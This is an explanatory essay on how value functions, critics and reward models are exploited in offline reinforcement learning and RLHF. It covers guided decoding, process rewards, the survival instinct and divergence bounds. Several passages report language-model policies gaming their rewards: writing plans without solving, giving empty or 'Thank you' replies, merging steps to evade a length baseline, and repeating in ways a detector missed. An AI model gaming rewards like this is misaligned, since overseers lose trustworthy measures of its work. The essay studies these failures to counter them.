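Maximizing a value function can fail even when the function has no errors. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial responses, extends each one, and discards those with the lowest values. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, each response has 20 tokens that are either 0 or 1. A response starting with 1 always earns 1/512. A response starting with 0 earns 1 if its last ten tokens are all 0, and nothing otherwise. The reference policy chooses tokens at random, so a first token of 0 has a value of 1/1,024, half that of a first token of 1.

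A beam search that keeps up to 512 partial responses has therefore discarded every response starting with 0 by the halfway point, and ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling tokens in proportion to probability times value gets an average reward of more than 1/3. The value function correctly predicts the reward if the reference policy continues, but the search could have continued much better.

### Consistent value functions

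Errors build up in the three-token example because the estimates are inconsistent with one another. A value function is consistent if the value of any text equals the average value after one more token, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities. This condition is the Bellman equation with no discounting and no reward before the end.

Let v be the true value of some text that contains no c. If the text ends in a, its estimated value is 1.1v, but the estimates after one more token average only 1.05v. If it ends in b, its estimated value is v, but those estimates again average 1.05v.

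Consistent estimates are the exact values for some final score, even if that score is wrong. The guided model then samples correctly for that score, and its errors don't grow with length. If consistent estimates are all within a factor of 1.1 of the true values, no finished response can be more than 1.21 times as likely as it should be. In the inconsistent example, a 400-token response consisting only of a's is about 120 million times too likely.

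One way to get consistent estimates is to derive them from a trained policy. Each new token multiplies the estimated value by the ratio of the token's probability under that policy to its probability under the reference policy. DPO's implicit reward is based on the same ratio. Rohatgi and colleagues think this may explain an earlier finding that implicit value functions guide token choices better than separately trained ones, although the implicit ones may be harder to learn. Consistent estimates can be inaccurate, however, and policies trained with DPO still overoptimize.

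### Backtracking

For inconsistent value functions, Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, which sometimes deletes the last token instead of adding one. It weights adding a token by the token's reference probability times the estimated value of the longer text, and deleting the last token by the estimated value of the current text.

In the three-token example with ε = 0.1, adding an a has weight 0.55v and adding a b has weight 0.5v. Deleting the last token has weight 1.1v if it is an a and v if it is a b, so VGB deletes a final a 51.2 percent of the time and a final b 48.8 percent. VGB therefore adds too many a's but also deletes them more often than b's.

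VGB moves between texts by adding or removing one token at a time. The weight of each move is the reference probability of the longer text times its estimated value, and it is the same in both directions. In the long run, VGB visits each text in proportion to the total weight of the moves available from it. A finished response has only one available move, removing its last token, and the weight of that move depends only on the response's own reference probability and final score. Errors in the values of unfinished texts therefore don't affect how often VGB visits each finished response relative to the others.

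The method is slow. For a response of H tokens, each attempt takes roughly H² steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, or 160,000 steps for 400 tokens. An attempt may end on an unfinished response, so the total grows roughly as H³, though a known modification lowers this to H².

The full guarantee also requires the final score to be exact. If a reward model supplies that score, backtracking corrects for the token-level critic's errors but still favors finished responses that the reward model overrates.

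A weaker guarantee allows errors in the final score and requires only that the estimates be accurate on average over text from the target distribution. Accuracy on the reference policy's text isn't enough. In one of the paper's examples, with 20 tokens, the average error on reference text is below 0.1 percent, yet the estimates contain no information about a response that makes up half of the target distribution. The reference policy almost never generates text that begins like this response, so errors there barely affect the average. Similarly, a critic in offline reinforcement learning can have a low average error on its dataset and still be wrong about actions that are rare in it.

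### Tests of backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues first trained value functions for the three-token task. VGB came closer to the correct distribution than token-by-token sampling, and its advantage grew with response length. The responses had only 5 to 10 tokens, so the experiment confirms the direction of the effect but not its size in long texts.

In a second artificial task, the correctness of certain choices was hard to predict until one token later. After the earliest stages of value training, VGB found correct responses in less time than token-by-token sampling, even though it also had to delete tokens.

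The researchers then trained a small transformer to write sequences of 32 matching brackets and tested it on unusual beginnings. They compared VGB with methods that sample several candidate blocks and choose among them by value, and they varied the block size and the number of candidates. With a reasonably well-trained value function, none of these settings matched VGB on both accuracy and variety, even when allowed to generate as much text as VGB.

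The results with a pretrained language model were more modest. When a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8 with VGB and 92.2 with token-by-token sampling, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods were about equal in the types of objects they used and the number of distinct test cases.

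In the last task, the same model wrote 32-token sentences without the letter "e". GPT-4o-mini generally judged VGB's sentences more coherent. The value function was a simple formula, which shows that even rough estimates can help if the method can undo a bad choice. The practical version of VGB stopped at the first finished response, so the proofs don't directly apply to it.

### Scoring blocks instead of tokens

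Another remedy is to use the value function less often. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a token-level value model but scores the text only after each block of 4,096 tokens, the size that worked best in its experiments. A solution of 16,000 tokens then goes through about four rounds of selection instead of 16,000, and each round discards half of the candidate blocks.

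Comparing blocks of tokens also helps when a value function's estimates lag. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the estimates are correct but always one token behind. They can't guide the choice of the next token, so token-by-token sampling does no better than the reference policy. A search that compared blocks of 100 tokens would lack information only about the last token in each block.

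To train their value model, Wang and colleagues collected partial solutions to 45,000 math problems from four models, had the smallest model finish them, and kept 2.5 million examples. The 1.5-billion-parameter value model learned to predict from any point in a completion whether it would end in a correct answer, end in a wrong answer, or run too long. It avoids bootstrapping errors because it learned from actual outcomes.

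The search was tested on four high-school competitions with 30 problems each. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters generated up to 256 solutions per problem.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Search with Qwen2.5-Math process reward model | 40.2% |
| Search with Math-Shepherd process reward model | 41.6% |
| Vote weighted by the value model, without search | 43.2% |
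| Search with the value model | 45.7% |

The search methods also chose their final answer by weighted vote. This worked much better than choosing the single highest-rated solution, as one would expect if some of the highest ratings are errors. A vote is less vulnerable to such errors because several solutions usually have to agree on an answer for it to win.

The value model was less reliable with a stronger language model. With a 14-billion-parameter model and a budget of 64 solutions, search averaged 61.0 percent and majority voting 59.6, but on one of the four competitions search scored 59.6 percent and voting 67.0. One possible reason is that the value model had learned to predict how well the 1.5-billion-parameter model would finish a solution. But the gap on that competition is only about two problems, so it may also be chance.

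More intensive search can exploit the model that guides it. Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that beam search with a process reward model became less accurate on easy math questions as the search budget grew. Rohatgi and colleagues mention several later studies that found weaknesses in such greedy searches and proposed adding randomness or accounting for uncertainty.

### Process rewards in training

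Process reward models score each step of a solution, such as a line of a calculation. Some predict whether the step is correct, as judged by people or another language model. Others, including Math-Shepherd, estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, which makes them value functions for steps. Used as rewards, these scores give the policy feedback throughout a solution, whereas checking the final answer gives feedback only at the end.

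Cheng and colleagues trained such a model on human judgments of individual steps. When it selected from 1,024 solutions to each problem in a standard math test, accuracy was 62.6 percent, compared with 57.4 percent for majority voting and 42.4 percent for a single attempt.

They then used the same scores to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the usual method, which adds up the rewards of all later steps, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five math benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent. Unlike selection, training can make previously rare solutions common. The KL penalty, with a weight of only 0.001, did little to prevent this.

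The policy had learned to write about how to approach a problem without solving it. Suppose a solution begins with three planning steps that earn 1 point each, followed by a neutral step that earns 0 and a wrong step that earns −0.8. The total points from each step onward are 2.2, 1.2, 0.2, −0.8 and −0.8. If we ignore the baseline, training makes the planning steps more likely and the attempted solution less likely.

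Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the lowest reward. In the example, every step then gets −0.8, so training makes the whole sequence less likely. This also prevents small errors from adding up. If the model overrates each of 100 steps by 0.1, the sum is 10 points too high, but the lowest score is only 0.1 too high. Like the altered Bellman equation in BSPO, PURE changes how scores combine across a response but doesn't change the scoring model.

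With PURE, training remained stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version averaged 49.3 percent. The process reward model was the same as before, so the improvement came from how PURE combined its scores. But at about step 270, the process reward rose while the accuracy of final answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or empty ones. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it scores each step without information about whether another will follow. PURE's use of the lowest step score may also favor short answers, because each extra step is another chance for a low score.

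The policy also exploited a baseline that penalized responses with more steps, by putting its entire solution into one very long step.

Adding a check of the final answer for a tenth of the problems prevented the late collapse and raised the best average to 53.3 percent. Training with only such checks, on all the problems, reached 48.3 percent. Most of the combined method's advantage came from one benchmark, where it scored 82.5 percent and the other two methods scored 60. On the other four benchmarks, it averaged about 46 percent, compared with about 45 for each of the other methods. The stable training is therefore better evidence that the checks help than the higher scores are.

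Even checking answers didn't always prevent a collapse. In a run with a different Qwen model and double the weight on process rewards, the policy began writing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in correct answers, so the answer checker accepted them. Training collapsed within five updates. Withholding rewards from responses that a program flagged as repetitive didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed.

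In its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek had already listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Wang and colleagues quote the report on the difficulty of defining a step in general reasoning, and Cheng and colleagues cite it on reward hacking with learned rewards. Cheng and colleagues consider it essential to keep retraining the process reward model as the policy changes, though each round would require new judgments of individual steps.

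## Where does the comparison break down?

The comparison breaks down where a remedy depends on information available in only one of the two settings. An offline agent usually has correct rewards but can't find out what an unrecorded action would lead to. Developers of a language model know exactly what state each token leads to, but their reward model may not match what people want. The settings also differ in how the learned score changes during training, what the labels measure and how good the starting policy is.

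### Wrong rewards and unknown consequences

Offline reinforcement learning usually treats the recorded rewards as correct. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the theoretical guarantees of offline learning hold only under this assumption. But the data don't show what follows the actions that the critic overrates. A reward model also lacks data on unfamiliar responses, but it can be wrong even about the responses people compared most often, because those people may have favored flattery or length.

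An uncertainty penalty helps only with error from sparse data. Suppose labelers consistently overrate flattering answers by 0.5 points, and the penalty shrinks as 1/√n with the number of comparisons n. The penalty is 0.1 after 100 comparisons and 0.01 after 10,000, but the bias is still 0.5. With more labels of the same kind, a pessimistic learner therefore discounts the wrong score less. Pessimism can carry over from offline RL to RLHF as a way to handle sparse data, but developers also need some independent check on the labels.

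### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Li and colleagues found that offline agents trained with wrong rewards often fail less badly than one might expect. They trained five offline algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. The table shows normalized scores for ATAC, an actor-critic algorithm with provable pessimism.

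| Dataset | Recorded behavior | Imitation | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium Hopper data, all three wrong rewards led to better policies than the true reward did. The algorithm's pessimism and the way the data was collected together explain this. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings are those in which it kept hopping, and in this dataset the score is almost proportional to the length. A pessimistic critic gives low values to everything outside the data, including anything that would happen after a recording ends. The actor therefore learns to reach states from which it can continue within the data, which for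 this robot means hopping. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. With zero rewards, the actor's episodes averaged 999.7 steps out of a possible 1,000, compared with 457 in the dataset.

The critic's pessimism about leaving the data can override even a negated reward. Suppose every recorded step has a reward of −1, and the critic assumes a reward of −2 per step forever once the agent leaves the data. At γ = 0.99, staying in the data is worth −100 and leaving after 50 steps is worth about −160, so the agent stays. But if the data included falls that ended the episode with no further penalty, falling after 50 steps would be worth about −40, and the agent would prefer to fall. For this reason, the experiments with wrong rewards left out the final transitions of falls. That change alone doesn't explain the high scores, since ATAC scored 88.1 with the true rewards and the same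 transitions removed.

Zero rewards contain no information about the task. The agent could only have learned what to do from which transitions the dataset includes, together with the penalty for leaving them. This is the sense in which a dataset and pessimism can stand in for a reward. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

maximize the return under the recorded rewards, subject to staying within the data

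If every policy that solves this problem is also good at the real task, an error in the rewards does little harm. The researchers call this property positive data bias and estimate it by dividing the best possible score by the gap between that score and the worst result among the three wrong rewards. With 100 as the best possible score, ATAC's results give an estimate of 11.8 for the medium Hopper data but only 1.7 for the HalfCheetah data. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, and that dataset contains runs with scores from 0 to nearly 100, so an agent can stay within the data and still perform badly.

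The effect also appeared in tasks with a goal. In a peg-insertion task with a robot arm, imitation succeeded 58 percent of the time, ATAC with true rewards 82 percent, and ATAC with negated rewards 92 percent. The recordings marked success as a permanent end state, while failed attempts were cut off after 500 steps, so pessimism again favored policies that succeed.

The result is less general than the best scores suggest, for two reasons. First, the researchers chose each algorithm's degree of pessimism separately for every dataset and every wrong reward, using the true score to pick among at most four settings, so the tuning used some information about the real task. Second, the result depended on the algorithm. On the medium Walker2d data, CQL scored 81.4 with true rewards and between 1.2 and 14.5 with wrong ones.

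### Why RLHF has less of this protection

The closest counterpart in RLHF is the KL penalty. With a reward of zero, the exact solution of the objective is the reference policy, so training neither harms nor improves the model. A negated reward is more dangerous. In Ziegler and colleagues' run with the sign reversed, the model learned to write what labelers would rate lowest, while the penalty kept the text fluent. The penalty also preserved ordinary language better than quality in the dialogue experiment.

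Fluent text includes many answers that people would dislike, just as the HalfCheetah data include many poor runs. One-step RLHF also has no equivalent of an episode that ends early because of a mistake. A bad response can be as long and complete as a good one, so staying near the data doesn't favor good responses.

Developers could try to create a positive bias by filtering the data. Li and colleagues did this for simulated robots by deleting every transition with a safety cost and then running ordinary offline algorithms. On many tasks, the agents performed comparably to those trained with the best specialized safe methods, but they far exceeded the cost limit on tasks that involved driving in circles. For a language model, the equivalent would be to remove bad responses from the data before training the reference policy. This would make them less likely, but a softmax never gives them zero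 probability.

A survival instinct can also preserve faults in the data. Li and colleagues warn that if a dataset contains racial or gender biases, relabeling it with a different reward may not remove them. A strict constraint to a biased reference policy would have the same drawback.

### Correcting the score during training

New experience corrects an online agent's critic, but correcting a reward model takes more than new text. An overrated response keeps its high score unless people judge it and developers retrain the model.

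In the Atari experiments, the passive agent improved greatly once 10 to 20 percent of its data came from its own play. Doing the same in RLHF would be expensive. The main summarization runs in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used up to 300,000 sampled responses, so labeling a tenth of them would require people to judge up to 30,000 responses per run. The share needed for text may be different, but the cost of labeling explains why that paper reweights old comparisons instead of collecting new ones.

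Unlike most critics, a reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains. Its error on a given response stays the same however long training lasts, so it can't show the runaway growth that bootstrapping causes. Remedies that stop errors from spreading through a critic's targets therefore don't apply to reward models. But a fixed model becomes outdated as the policy changes.

If training uses a token-level critic, replacing the reward model partway through leaves the critic predicting the old model's scores. Ackermann and colleagues therefore reset the critic whenever they introduced a new reward model. They got better results when they waited for more policy updates before retraining the reward model, and suspect that frequent changes leave the critic inaccurate for too much of the training.

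The contrast depends on the algorithm as well as the field. Some offline methods, including IQL, can finish training the critic before they derive a policy from it. The policy then maximizes a fixed score, as it does in RLHF.

### Known and unknown dynamics

Adding a token to a text has a known result, so a language model can complete any partial response several times and average the learned rewards, as VinePPO does. An offline agent can't do the same from a recorded state because it can't observe how the environment would react to its new actions.

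This difference matters for remedies against accumulated error. Park and colleagues greatly improved results on their long robot tasks by shortening the chain of estimates. They note that errors do not accumulate this way in the targets of next-token prediction, the usual method for training a language model on text.

Shortening the chain can lose information when the dynamics are unknown. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training only on segments of a fixed length can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even in simple deterministic environments with unlimited data. Suppose one of two doors leads to a prize 20 steps later. A learner that judges each door only by the rewards in the next 10 steps scores both as zero. RLHF can avoid this loss because the policy can finish every response before the reward model scores it. It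 needs the offline remedies for long horizons only if developers add a bootstrapped critic or divide the response into separately rewarded steps.

Sampling also makes unfamiliar states less of a problem for an RLHF policy. An offline actor trains on recorded states and then reaches others through its own actions. An RLHF policy trains on partial responses it generates, so it encounters similar ones after deployment if the prompts are similar. Sampling does not make these responses more familiar to the reward model.

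### What comparisons leave undetermined

A recorded reward has a fixed scale and zero. In Hopper, for example, the robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright. Adding another point per step would change the task by making survival more valuable relative to speed. In one-step RLHF, by contrast, adding a point to every response's reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

This freedom causes trouble for remedies that combine scores or compare them with a fixed value. Eisenstein and colleagues gave their ensemble members a common zero, which solves the problem for combining scores but not for comparing them with a fixed value. Under their method, two responses that differ by 2 points tend toward scores of 1 and −1 whether both are excellent or both are terrible, so the zero doesn't mark an acceptable response.

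Labels for individual responses, such as ratings of toxicity or factual accuracy, remove this problem, so developers can combine reward models trained on them without adjustment. Such labels also better suit a fixed penalty like the one BSPO gives to unsupported tokens. With comparison data, a value of −15 may be extremely low for one reward model and ordinary for another unless someone first aligns their scales.

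### Poor and competent starting points

The behavior policy in offline reinforcement learning may be very poor. The average score is 1.2 in the random Hopper data and 15.0 in the medium replay data. On the replay data, ATAC with true rewards reached 101.5, so strictly requiring it to match the recorded behavior would have prevented most of the improvement.

RLHF usually starts from a model that already writes usable text. If the penalty for departing from it is too strong, developers still have that model, so the excess does less harm than it would for a robot trained on random behavior. But a competent starting model can still be far from the best achievable result. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the smaller Pythia model's summaries beat the reference summaries 17.8 percent of the time before reinforcement learning and 62.9 percent after ordinary PPO.

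Competence also varies by prompt. A model may write good emails but almost never solve a hard mathematics problem. A penalty that works well for the emails may then keep the model almost always failing on the mathematics problem.

### Is the critic the main bottleneck?

The comparison gives critic exploitation a central place in offline reinforcement learning. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) challenge the underlying view that inaccurate critics are the main obstacle to good performance. They consider three possible causes of poor performance: an inaccurate critic, a poor method for deriving the policy from it, and a policy that generalizes badly to the states it reaches in use. To separate the first two, they trained the critic and the policy on different amounts of data and compared how much a shortage of data for each hurt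 performance. The experiments covered eight environments and 15,488 runs.

The method for deriving the policy often mattered more than the method for training the critic. One popular method copies recorded actions with weights of e^(αA), where A is an action's estimated advantage. An action with an exponent of 10 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with an exponent of 2, so a few examples may dominate training. The alternative maximizes the critic's estimate with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, much as TD3+BC does. It matched or beat weighted copying in 15 of 16 settings. On a walking task with varied exploratory data, it scored 191 and weighted copying scored 99, with critics trained in the same way.

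The main exception was a large ant maze, where rewards were sparse, the recorded trajectories were long and far from optimal, and how the critic was trained mattered more.

Park and colleagues let offline agents continue training online on six tasks and compared the agents' actions with an expert's. In many of the tasks, the actions became more accurate in states the agents reached themselves, but accuracy hardly changed in states recorded in the offline data. The researchers conclude that current methods may already learn nearly the best actions for recorded states, and that poor generalization to new states often limits their performance.

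One of the proposed remedies even increases optimization against the critic. At test time, it moves each of the policy's actions a step up the fixed critic's gradient, and this improved performance on many tasks. If exploitation had been the immediate limit on performance in those tasks, the extra step should have made the results worse.

This is strong evidence against blaming every offline failure on an exploited critic, but weaker evidence that exploitation is unimportant. The comparison of critics and policies covered only methods that train the critic without using the policy's actions, so overrated actions from the policy couldn't enter the training targets. Every method for deriving the policy also kept it near the data to avoid exploiting the critic's errors. The study therefore measured what limits performance once these protections are in place. In another ant maze, when the researchers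 weakened the penalty for departing from recorded actions, performance came to depend mainly on how much data the critic was trained on.

In later work from 2025, Park and colleagues used more expressive policies and 100 times as much data to remove the earlier bottlenecks, but critic errors that accumulated over long horizons again limited performance. Neither networks with up to 591 million parameters nor ensembles of critics solved the problem. The main bottleneck evidently depends on the length of the task, the amount of data and the protections already in use.

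The 2024 study also recommends collecting varied data, even if the recorded actions are worse. Li and colleagues found that varied data can hurt when the rewards are wrong. These findings are compatible because varied data gives a learner more policies to choose from, which helps if it can recognize the good ones but can lead it to a bad one if its reward is misleading. RLHF developers have less reason to trust their labels, so they can't simply adopt the advice to collect varied data.

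### The case for a common statistical core

Despite these differences, the central failure is arguably the same. In both fields, training fits a score to one distribution of behavior, and optimization then selects behavior from another. The loss can be split into overrating and underrating whether the score comes from a critic or a reward model.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* supports this view by treating overoptimization as distribution shift. In its simplest experiment, which combines features of both fields, a policy chooses a point on a square, much as a robot chooses a continuous motor command, and a small reward model learns from comparisons of points. As the policy changed, the reward model became less accurate on its choices, and the true reward rose and then fell. After the researchers retrained the reward model with weights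 that favored comparisons relevant to the new policy, the true reward improved again. Three rounds of this process brought the policy close to the best possible result.

The paper's theory depends on coverage in a familiar way, since the error bound for the reweighted reward model grows with the largest weight any comparison can have. If each response in a pair can be up to 10 times as likely under the current policy as under the starting one, the weight can reach 100. Keeping the same bound would then take roughly 10,000 times as many comparisons as with a maximum weight of 1.

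The argument for the comparison is convincing as a diagnosis of estimation error. It is less useful for choosing a remedy, since the same mismatch may require trying new actions in offline reinforcement learning but collecting new human judgments in reward modeling. It also depends on the assumption that more relevant data would lead to the right score, which is false if the human judgments are biased.

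### Cases between the two fields

Several forms of training blur these distinctions. If people label new responses after each round of RLHF, the reward model stays fixed during a round but learns from the policy's responses between rounds. Frequent labeling makes the process resemble online reinforcement learning, with human judgment in place of the environment's reward. The new labels can reduce the reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses, but they don't correct errors in the human judgments.

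Automatically checked rewards make repair even easier. When a program tests each piece of code that a model writes, every attempt gets a new label. Overrated code can then fail the tests and lose its reward, much as an overrated action yields less than predicted when an online agent tries it. The remaining danger is an incomplete check, such as the answer checker that accepted long, repetitive solutions in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Better tests can help with that, unlike ensembles of learned scores.

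Language models that act in real environments lose the advantage of known dynamics. If a model books travel through a website, the next state includes the site's response as well as the model's text. As in other offline reinforcement learning, developers who train it only on old sessions can't find out what a different click would have done, and the model may reach states those sessions don't cover. They may also have to rely on an unreliable learned reward.

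The survival instinct, an agent's preference for staying within the data, could help or hurt in this setting. If operators stop sessions after serious mistakes, long recordings tend to show good behavior, as in Hopper. If failed bookings drag on while successful ones end quickly, the agent may learn to prolong failure. Recording success as a permanent end state would remove much of that incentive, as it did in the robot arm tasks.

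| Difference | Offline reinforcement learning | RLHF | Consequence for remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of error | Rewards usually correct, consequences unknown | Labels may misstate what people want | Pessimism helps with sparse data but not with biased labels |
| Repair | Trying an action reveals its reward | New text needs new labels | Fresh experience helps only with fresh judgments |
| Moving target | Critic usually changes with the policy | Reward model usually fixed | RLHF needs updated scores more than limits on bootstrapping |
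| Dynamics | Unknown outside the data | Known for plain text | Complete sampled responses can replace chains of estimates |
| Labels | Rewards with a fixed zero | Differences within a prompt | Ensemble minimums and fixed penalties need a common scale |
| Starting point | Possibly poor | Usually competent | Staying close usually costs less in RLHF |

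## How close to human text must an RLHF policy stay?

No single distance is safe for every RLHF policy. The safe distance depends on how large the reward model's errors are, how extreme they get in rare responses, and how well the human comparisons cover the responses the policy moves toward. It also depends on how distance is measured, because a policy can stay close to its reference policy in KL divergence and still write a badly overrated response one time in ten.

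An RLHF policy that stays close to its reference policy may still do things that people never do, because the reference policy only imitates human writing.

### A bound for well-behaved errors

The true reward rises only while the proxy score grows faster than its average error. Predicting when the true reward will stop rising therefore requires a bound on how fast that error can grow as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

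For well-behaved errors, the limit is

rise in average error ≤ σ√(2 × KL)

Errors are sub-Gaussian if extreme values are no more common under the reference policy than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For such errors, with σ = 0.5 and a divergence of 8 nats from the reference policy, the average error can rise by at most 2.0. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this bound for rewards, and the same proof works for errors.

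The proof starts from a general inequality. For an error X that averages zero under the reference policy, and any positive number λ,

average X under the new policy ≤ (KL + ln E[e^(λX)]) / λ

where E is the average under the reference policy. If X is sub-Gaussian, the logarithm is at most λ²σ²/2, so the right side is at most KL/λ + λσ²/2. This is smallest at λ = √(2 × KL)/σ, which gives the bound. In the example, λ is 8 and each of the two terms is 1.

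The bound is nearly exact in some cases. If errors are normal with σ = 0.5, picking the largest of 1,000 gives an average error of 1.62. This selection corresponds to 5.9 nats, where the bound is 1.72.

But the bound doesn't provide a stopping point. Suppose the proxy scores are also normal, with a standard deviation of 1. The exact solution of the RLHF objective then raises the average proxy score by √(2 × KL), so the true reward rises by at least 0.5√(2 × KL). The guaranteed gain is 2 points at 8 nats and 4 points at 32 nats, and it keeps growing as KL increases. If σ were above 1, no gain would be guaranteed at any KL.

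Errors with somewhat fatter tails can produce a peak. Mroueh also considers sub-gamma errors, whose extremes thin out only exponentially. For these, the limit has an extra term c × KL, where c is larger for fatter tails. With c = 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, the guaranteed true gain is

0.5√(2 × KL) − 0.1 × KL

The worst-case guarantee peaks at 1.25 points, at a distance of 12.5 nats. It has the same form as the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling, but it doesn't explain why their gold scores fell. The guarantee shows that a safe distance can depend heavily on c, which a developer would have to estimate from extreme errors that rarely occur.

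The same mathematics limits how much a policy can gain while staying close. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that true reward can improve by at most the order of √KL. If the true reward is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, raising its average by 3 points takes a KL divergence of at least 4.5 nats.

### Rare responses and heavy tails

Suppose the reference policy writes a certain response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 10 points but scores everything else correctly. A new policy writes this response 10 percent of the time and leaves the others in their old proportions. Its divergence is

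0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.000001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.999999) = 1.151 − 0.095 = 1.06 nats

The average error, however, has risen from almost zero to 1.0. KL divergence stays small because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. The policy has made the response 100,000 times as likely, but the natural logarithm of 100,000 is only 11.5, and it has a weight of one tenth in that average.

Under the reference policy, this error has a standard deviation of 0.01, but σ must also be large enough to account for the extremes. The smallest valid σ here is about 1.9, which allows the average error to rise by up to 2.8. Using the standard deviation as σ would give a limit of only 0.015. A developer who checked 100,000 samples from the reference policy would have about a 90 percent chance of missing the overrated response and finding no errors in the reward model.

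Choosing the best of seven responses gives a similar divergence, about 1.09 nats, but it can't make any response more than seven times as likely, so the overrated response would appear at most seven times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such cap, so equal KL divergences don't imply equal exposure to rare errors.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while the true reward barely changes. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

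For example, suppose an error above t has probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. Raising the probability of errors above 100 from one in a million to 1 percent creates a divergence of 0.08 nats. Raising the probability of errors above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in 10,000 creates a divergence of only 0.002 nats. Either change raises the average error by at least about 1 point. By moving further into the tail, a policy can get the same increase with almost no divergence, or a larger increase with very little.

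If the error has light tails and is independent of the true reward, and the true reward is unbounded, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Long-run overoptimization therefore requires heavy tails or some dependence between the error and the true reward, for example when padding an answer raises the error and lowers the true reward.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for ordinary text from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. For random token strings, it was unclear whether one of the models had heavy-tailed scores. They also searched by optimization for strings with unusually high scores. The chat model would almost never write the best one, so producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and it would raise the average score by only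 about 0.02.

This is some evidence that these reward models don't fail in the extreme way. But the tests measured scores instead of errors, and no search can cover all possible strings. Capping the scores would rule out unlimited errors, but it wouldn't help with the one-in-a-million response, whose error is only 10 points.

### Chi-squared divergence and coverage

For the policy that writes the rare response 10 percent of the time, chi-squared divergence is

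0.1² / 0.000001 + 0.9² / 0.999999 − 1 ≈ 10,000

It reacts so strongly because it uses the probability ratio itself instead of the logarithm. It also gives a bound that needs no assumption about tails beyond a finite standard deviation:

rise in average error ≤ standard deviation of the error × √(chi-squared divergence)

In the example, this is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0, which equals the actual rise. Holding chi-squared divergence to 100 would limit the rise to 0.1.

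If the errors are well behaved, the bound is much too loose. According to Mroueh, the best of 1,000 responses has a chi-squared divergence of up to about 499, so with a standard deviation of 0.5 the bound allows a rise of 11.2, compared with 1.72 for the KL bound. A developer who has never seen the rare response also can't measure its contribution to the standard deviation, a problem that affects σ too. And if the probability of an error above t were 1/t^1.5, the standard deviation would be infinite, and a policy could add a point to the average error with almost no chi-squared divergence.

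Still, chi-squared divergence has a direct link to offline reinforcement learning. If the coverage number C is defined by the average ratio between a policy's probabilities and the reference policy's, instead of the largest ratio as before, it equals exactly 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this link to bring the single-policy guarantee to language models. They ask whether overoptimization happens because the comparisons contain too little information or because the algorithm makes poor use of them, and conclude that the algorithm is at least part of the cause.

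Their method, χPO, makes one change to DPO's loss, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio z with z + ln z. This amounts to penalizing chi-squared divergence plus KL divergence. They keep the KL term because the shortcut that lets DPO skip the reward model depends on it.

Suppose a response with a reference probability of one in a million scores 10 points above all the others, and β is 1. With the KL penalty alone, the best policy multiplies the response's probability by about 22,000 before rescaling, so it produces the response 2.2 percent of the time. Under χPO's penalty, the ratio z of the policy's probability to the reference probability solves z + ln z = 11, which gives about 8.8, so the policy produces the response roughly nine times in a million.

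With n comparisons sampled from the reference policy, and a suitable β, the expected reward that χPO loses compared with a chosen benchmark policy is at most a constant times

V × e^(2R) × √(C × ln(|Π|/δ) / n)

Here C is the benchmark policy's coverage number, R is the range of the true reward, V is the range of the rewards implied by the candidate policies, |Π| is the number of candidates and δ is the accepted chance of failure. As in the theorems on offline learning, only the benchmark needs good coverage. DPO has no such guarantee, because poor coverage of any candidate policy can worsen its results.

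The formula is of little use for choosing a penalty. The factor e^(2R) is about 7 when R is 1 and 22,000 when R is 5. The best β also depends on the benchmark's coverage and true reward, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. The theorem assumes that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. For more general preferences, such as cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee based on single-policy coverage.

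### Penalizing the states a policy reaches

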